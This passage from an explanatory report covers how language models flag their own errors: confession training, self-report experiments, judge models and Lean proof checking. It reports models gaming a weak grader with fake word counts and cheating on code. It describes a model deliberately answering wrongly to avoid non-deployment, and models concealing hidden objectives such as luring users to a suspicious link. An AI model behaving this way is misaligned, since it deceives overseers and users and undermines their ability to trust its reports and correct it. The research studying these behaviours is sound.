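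Developers can publish much lower hallucination rates than outside testers do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis' figure for the same model is 50%, but it comes from a different test, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Comparing products doesn't show why one model guesses more than another, because the models differ in size, training data, rewards and reasoning effort all at once. They also fail on different questions, so each model's guess rate covers a different set. Across all their models, Jackson and colleagues found that general ability did not reliably predict the guess rate, although one pair could suggest a tradeoff between solving and self-judging. In 2025, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a guess rate of 81%, while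 the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a guess rate of 26%. To isolate the effect of training, researchers have to change the reward and keep the rest of the model the same, as Shi and colleagues did when they measured refusals.

### Rewarding a separate report

A model that loses reward for admitting a fault has an incentive to hide it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, about its own answer.

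1. The model answers the user, and the answer earns a reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
2. A system message asks for a report. The model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain.
3. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score trains only the report and never changes the reward for the answer.

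If a model's answer earns full reward by fooling the grader, the model loses nothing by reporting this afterwards and earns a further reward for doing so.

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that were unlike those in its training and were designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and invented facts. Averaged over these tests, the model had a 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and then failing to report it.

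This figure appears from its wording to be a share of all responses, not of violations. If so, the share of violations that the reports missed depends on how often the model broke instructions. The reports would have missed about 9% of violations if the model broke instructions half the time, and 22% if it did so a fifth of the time.

Another experiment tested whether the reports stay honest when the grader is easy to fool. The task was to write text with a fixed number of words in each sentence, and a weaker model that counted badly graded both the answers and the reports. The solver learned to write the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whether or not the count was right. The grader caught fewer and fewer of the failures, but the reports improved until they disclosed nearly all of them.

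Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare rewards to explain why a model might cheat on a task and then admit it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing code that solves a problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with code that doesn't. Cheating then earns more on average than trying to solve the problem. When the model reports on its work, a false denial might also fool the grader half the time, but an honest admission earns more if the grader can confirm it more than half the time. Admissions are easy to confirm because they point to the fault, which the grader would otherwise have to find.

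The same argument is weaker when the model has not noticed its mistake. It then has no fault to point to, and its report that the answer is correct may also convince the grader. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed violations involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not recognised.

The benefit of the training is also uncertain. Barak and colleagues compared a model's reports before and after a newer training run. When nothing had gone wrong, the reports were already mostly accurate before training. When something had gone wrong, training made the model more likely to state that it had failed a particular requirement, where before it had often expressed uncertainty. This is a useful improvement, but the reports could have become more thorough or more decisive rather than more honest.

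In one test, however, the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, it more often admitted the wrong answers in its reports without giving the reason for them. A report with fixed headings can also leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

### Unrecognised and unreported errors

A model can fail to flag an error because it doesn't recognise it or because it doesn't report it. If the model recognises a share $k$ of its errors and reports a share $r$ of those, its error-detection rate is

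$$\mathrm{TNR} = k\,r,$$

assuming that it never flags an unrecognised error by chance. A model that recognises 60% of its errors and reports half of them detects 30%. Honest reporting could double this to 60%, but the other 40% would still get through.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to report errors and then tested it. They used 385 school-level questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The model learned to give both kinds of answer and, when asked afterwards, to say correctly whether its answer was true.

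They then gave the model long tasks with a second, hidden objective, such as getting a user to open a suspicious link, and told it to keep that objective secret. Before the training, the model always denied having a hidden objective when asked directly. Afterwards, its answers almost perfectly distinguished runs with a hidden objective from runs without one, with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of admissions that are true. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

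The hidden objective was written in the prompt, so the model only had to report it. The school-level questions were similar, since the model could already recognise nearly all the wrong answers. The training therefore affected $r$ and had little room to improve $k$.

A further experiment more directly separated accuracy from agreement with the model's beliefs. Li and colleagues chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, and treated that answer as the model's belief. They trained one copy to call its usual answer false and the correct answer true. Although these statements were accurate, most of the effect on openness about hidden objectives disappeared. They trained another copy to call its usual wrong answer true and the correct answer false, and much of the effect returned. The model became more open about hidden objectives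 when its reports matched its existing beliefs, even wrong ones.

This training had little effect on solving. The model tended to give short answers without reasoning, which lowered its scores on three difficult benchmarks, but prompting it to reason step by step restored them. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's, the model followed the system instruction less often, in 61% of cases instead of 72%. That may explain part of the result, because admitting the hidden objective meant disobeying an instruction to conceal it. The model was also just as likely to pursue the hidden objective after the training as before.

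A second attempt can help show whether a model can't recognise an error or failed to report it. If the model gets the right answer or finds the error when it starts again, the information was available and the original report was at fault. If it repeats the error, as Jin and colleagues' medical-image models usually did, it probably can't recognise the error, and rewarding honest reports would help little.

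### Asking the same model again

Asking about the answer in a new conversation is the simplest alternative to asking a model about it right after the model has given it. This makes the model less lenient, but its gaps in knowledge remain.

Having a model check a solution can cost much less than having it write one, because providers charge less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, writing a 20,000-token solution costs 80 cents, while reading it in a new conversation and writing a 4,000-token assessment costs 32 cents. If the model solves the problem again as part of the check, the check costs about as much as the original solution.

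A judge in a new conversation also has only what the user passes on, so it may have no sign that the solver guessed a figure or skipped a test. A model writes a confession in the same conversation as its answer, so it can still use its internal states from writing that answer. Barak and colleagues suggest that this may make the report more accurate, but they had not yet compared confessions with reports on another model's work. The two checks can therefore complement each other, with the confession reporting what the solver did and the new conversation judging whether the result is right.

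### Asking a different model

A different model may have knowledge the solver lacks, but Jain found that it helps as a judge only if it is strong enough. In those tests, majority voting could not replace a strong judge on AIME problems because the solver's answers varied too much.

Adding a second judge also changes the number of correct and false flags. The table assumes a solver that is right 95% of the time and two judges that each accept 90% of right answers and detect 50% of errors, with each judge making its mistakes independently of the other.

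| Rule for flagging an answer | Flags per 1,000 answers | Justified flags | Wrong answers among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge flags it | 120 | 21% | 2.8% |
| At least one of two judges flags it | 218 | 17% | 1.6% |
| Both judges flag it | 22 | 57% | 3.8% |

If missed errors could do serious harm, people should check every answer that either judge flags, although this produces more false alarms. If they have time to check only a few answers, they should start with those that both judges flag. A second judge doesn't help if it always makes the same mistakes as the first, and two runs of the same model are likely to be closer to that extreme than two different models are.

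A second strong model is expensive if it repeats the work. Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task in its general index of model ability at $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7.76 for Gemini 4 Carbon, so having Carbon redo each of Opus's tasks would add 77% to the bill. The user may also have to share confidential material with a second company. Users of the strongest available model have to rely on judge models of similar or lower ability, which may have learned the same mistakes from similar training text.

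### Formal checkers

A formal checker avoids these problems for mathematics that people or models can express in its language. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, they write both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. AI developers used Lean to check several of the proofs that their models found in 2026. Jain argues that systems which learn from their own answers need outside checks of this kind.

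Neither a persuasive argument nor a gap in the solver's knowledge affects how Lean checks a proof. Its acceptance is also equally reliable however accurate the solver is. If a model writes 1,000 proofs and only ten are valid, the proofs that Lean accepts are still valid. A rejection is less informative, because the idea behind a proof may be sound even if the code leaves out a step or contains a small mistake.

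Most of the work is in translating the proof into Lean, since running the checker usually takes little computation. Proofs written for people skip steps that seem obvious, but Lean requires every step. A proof in a new area may also require definitions and earlier theorems that nobody has yet written in Lean. Models can now do much of this work, and they can use the checker's error messages to repair their code. A failed attempt uses computation but doesn't lead the checker to accept a false proof.

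Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant to prove. If a theorem assumes by mistake that a number is both greater than 3 and less than 2, any conclusion about that number follows, and Lean will accept the proof. An expert still has to read the statement and its definitions, although these are often far shorter than the proof.

Few other questions can be checked this strictly. Software developers can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but they more often run tests, which find errors only in the cases they cover. People have to check a birth date or a medical diagnosis against records, measurements or an expert's judgment, because neither follows from axioms.
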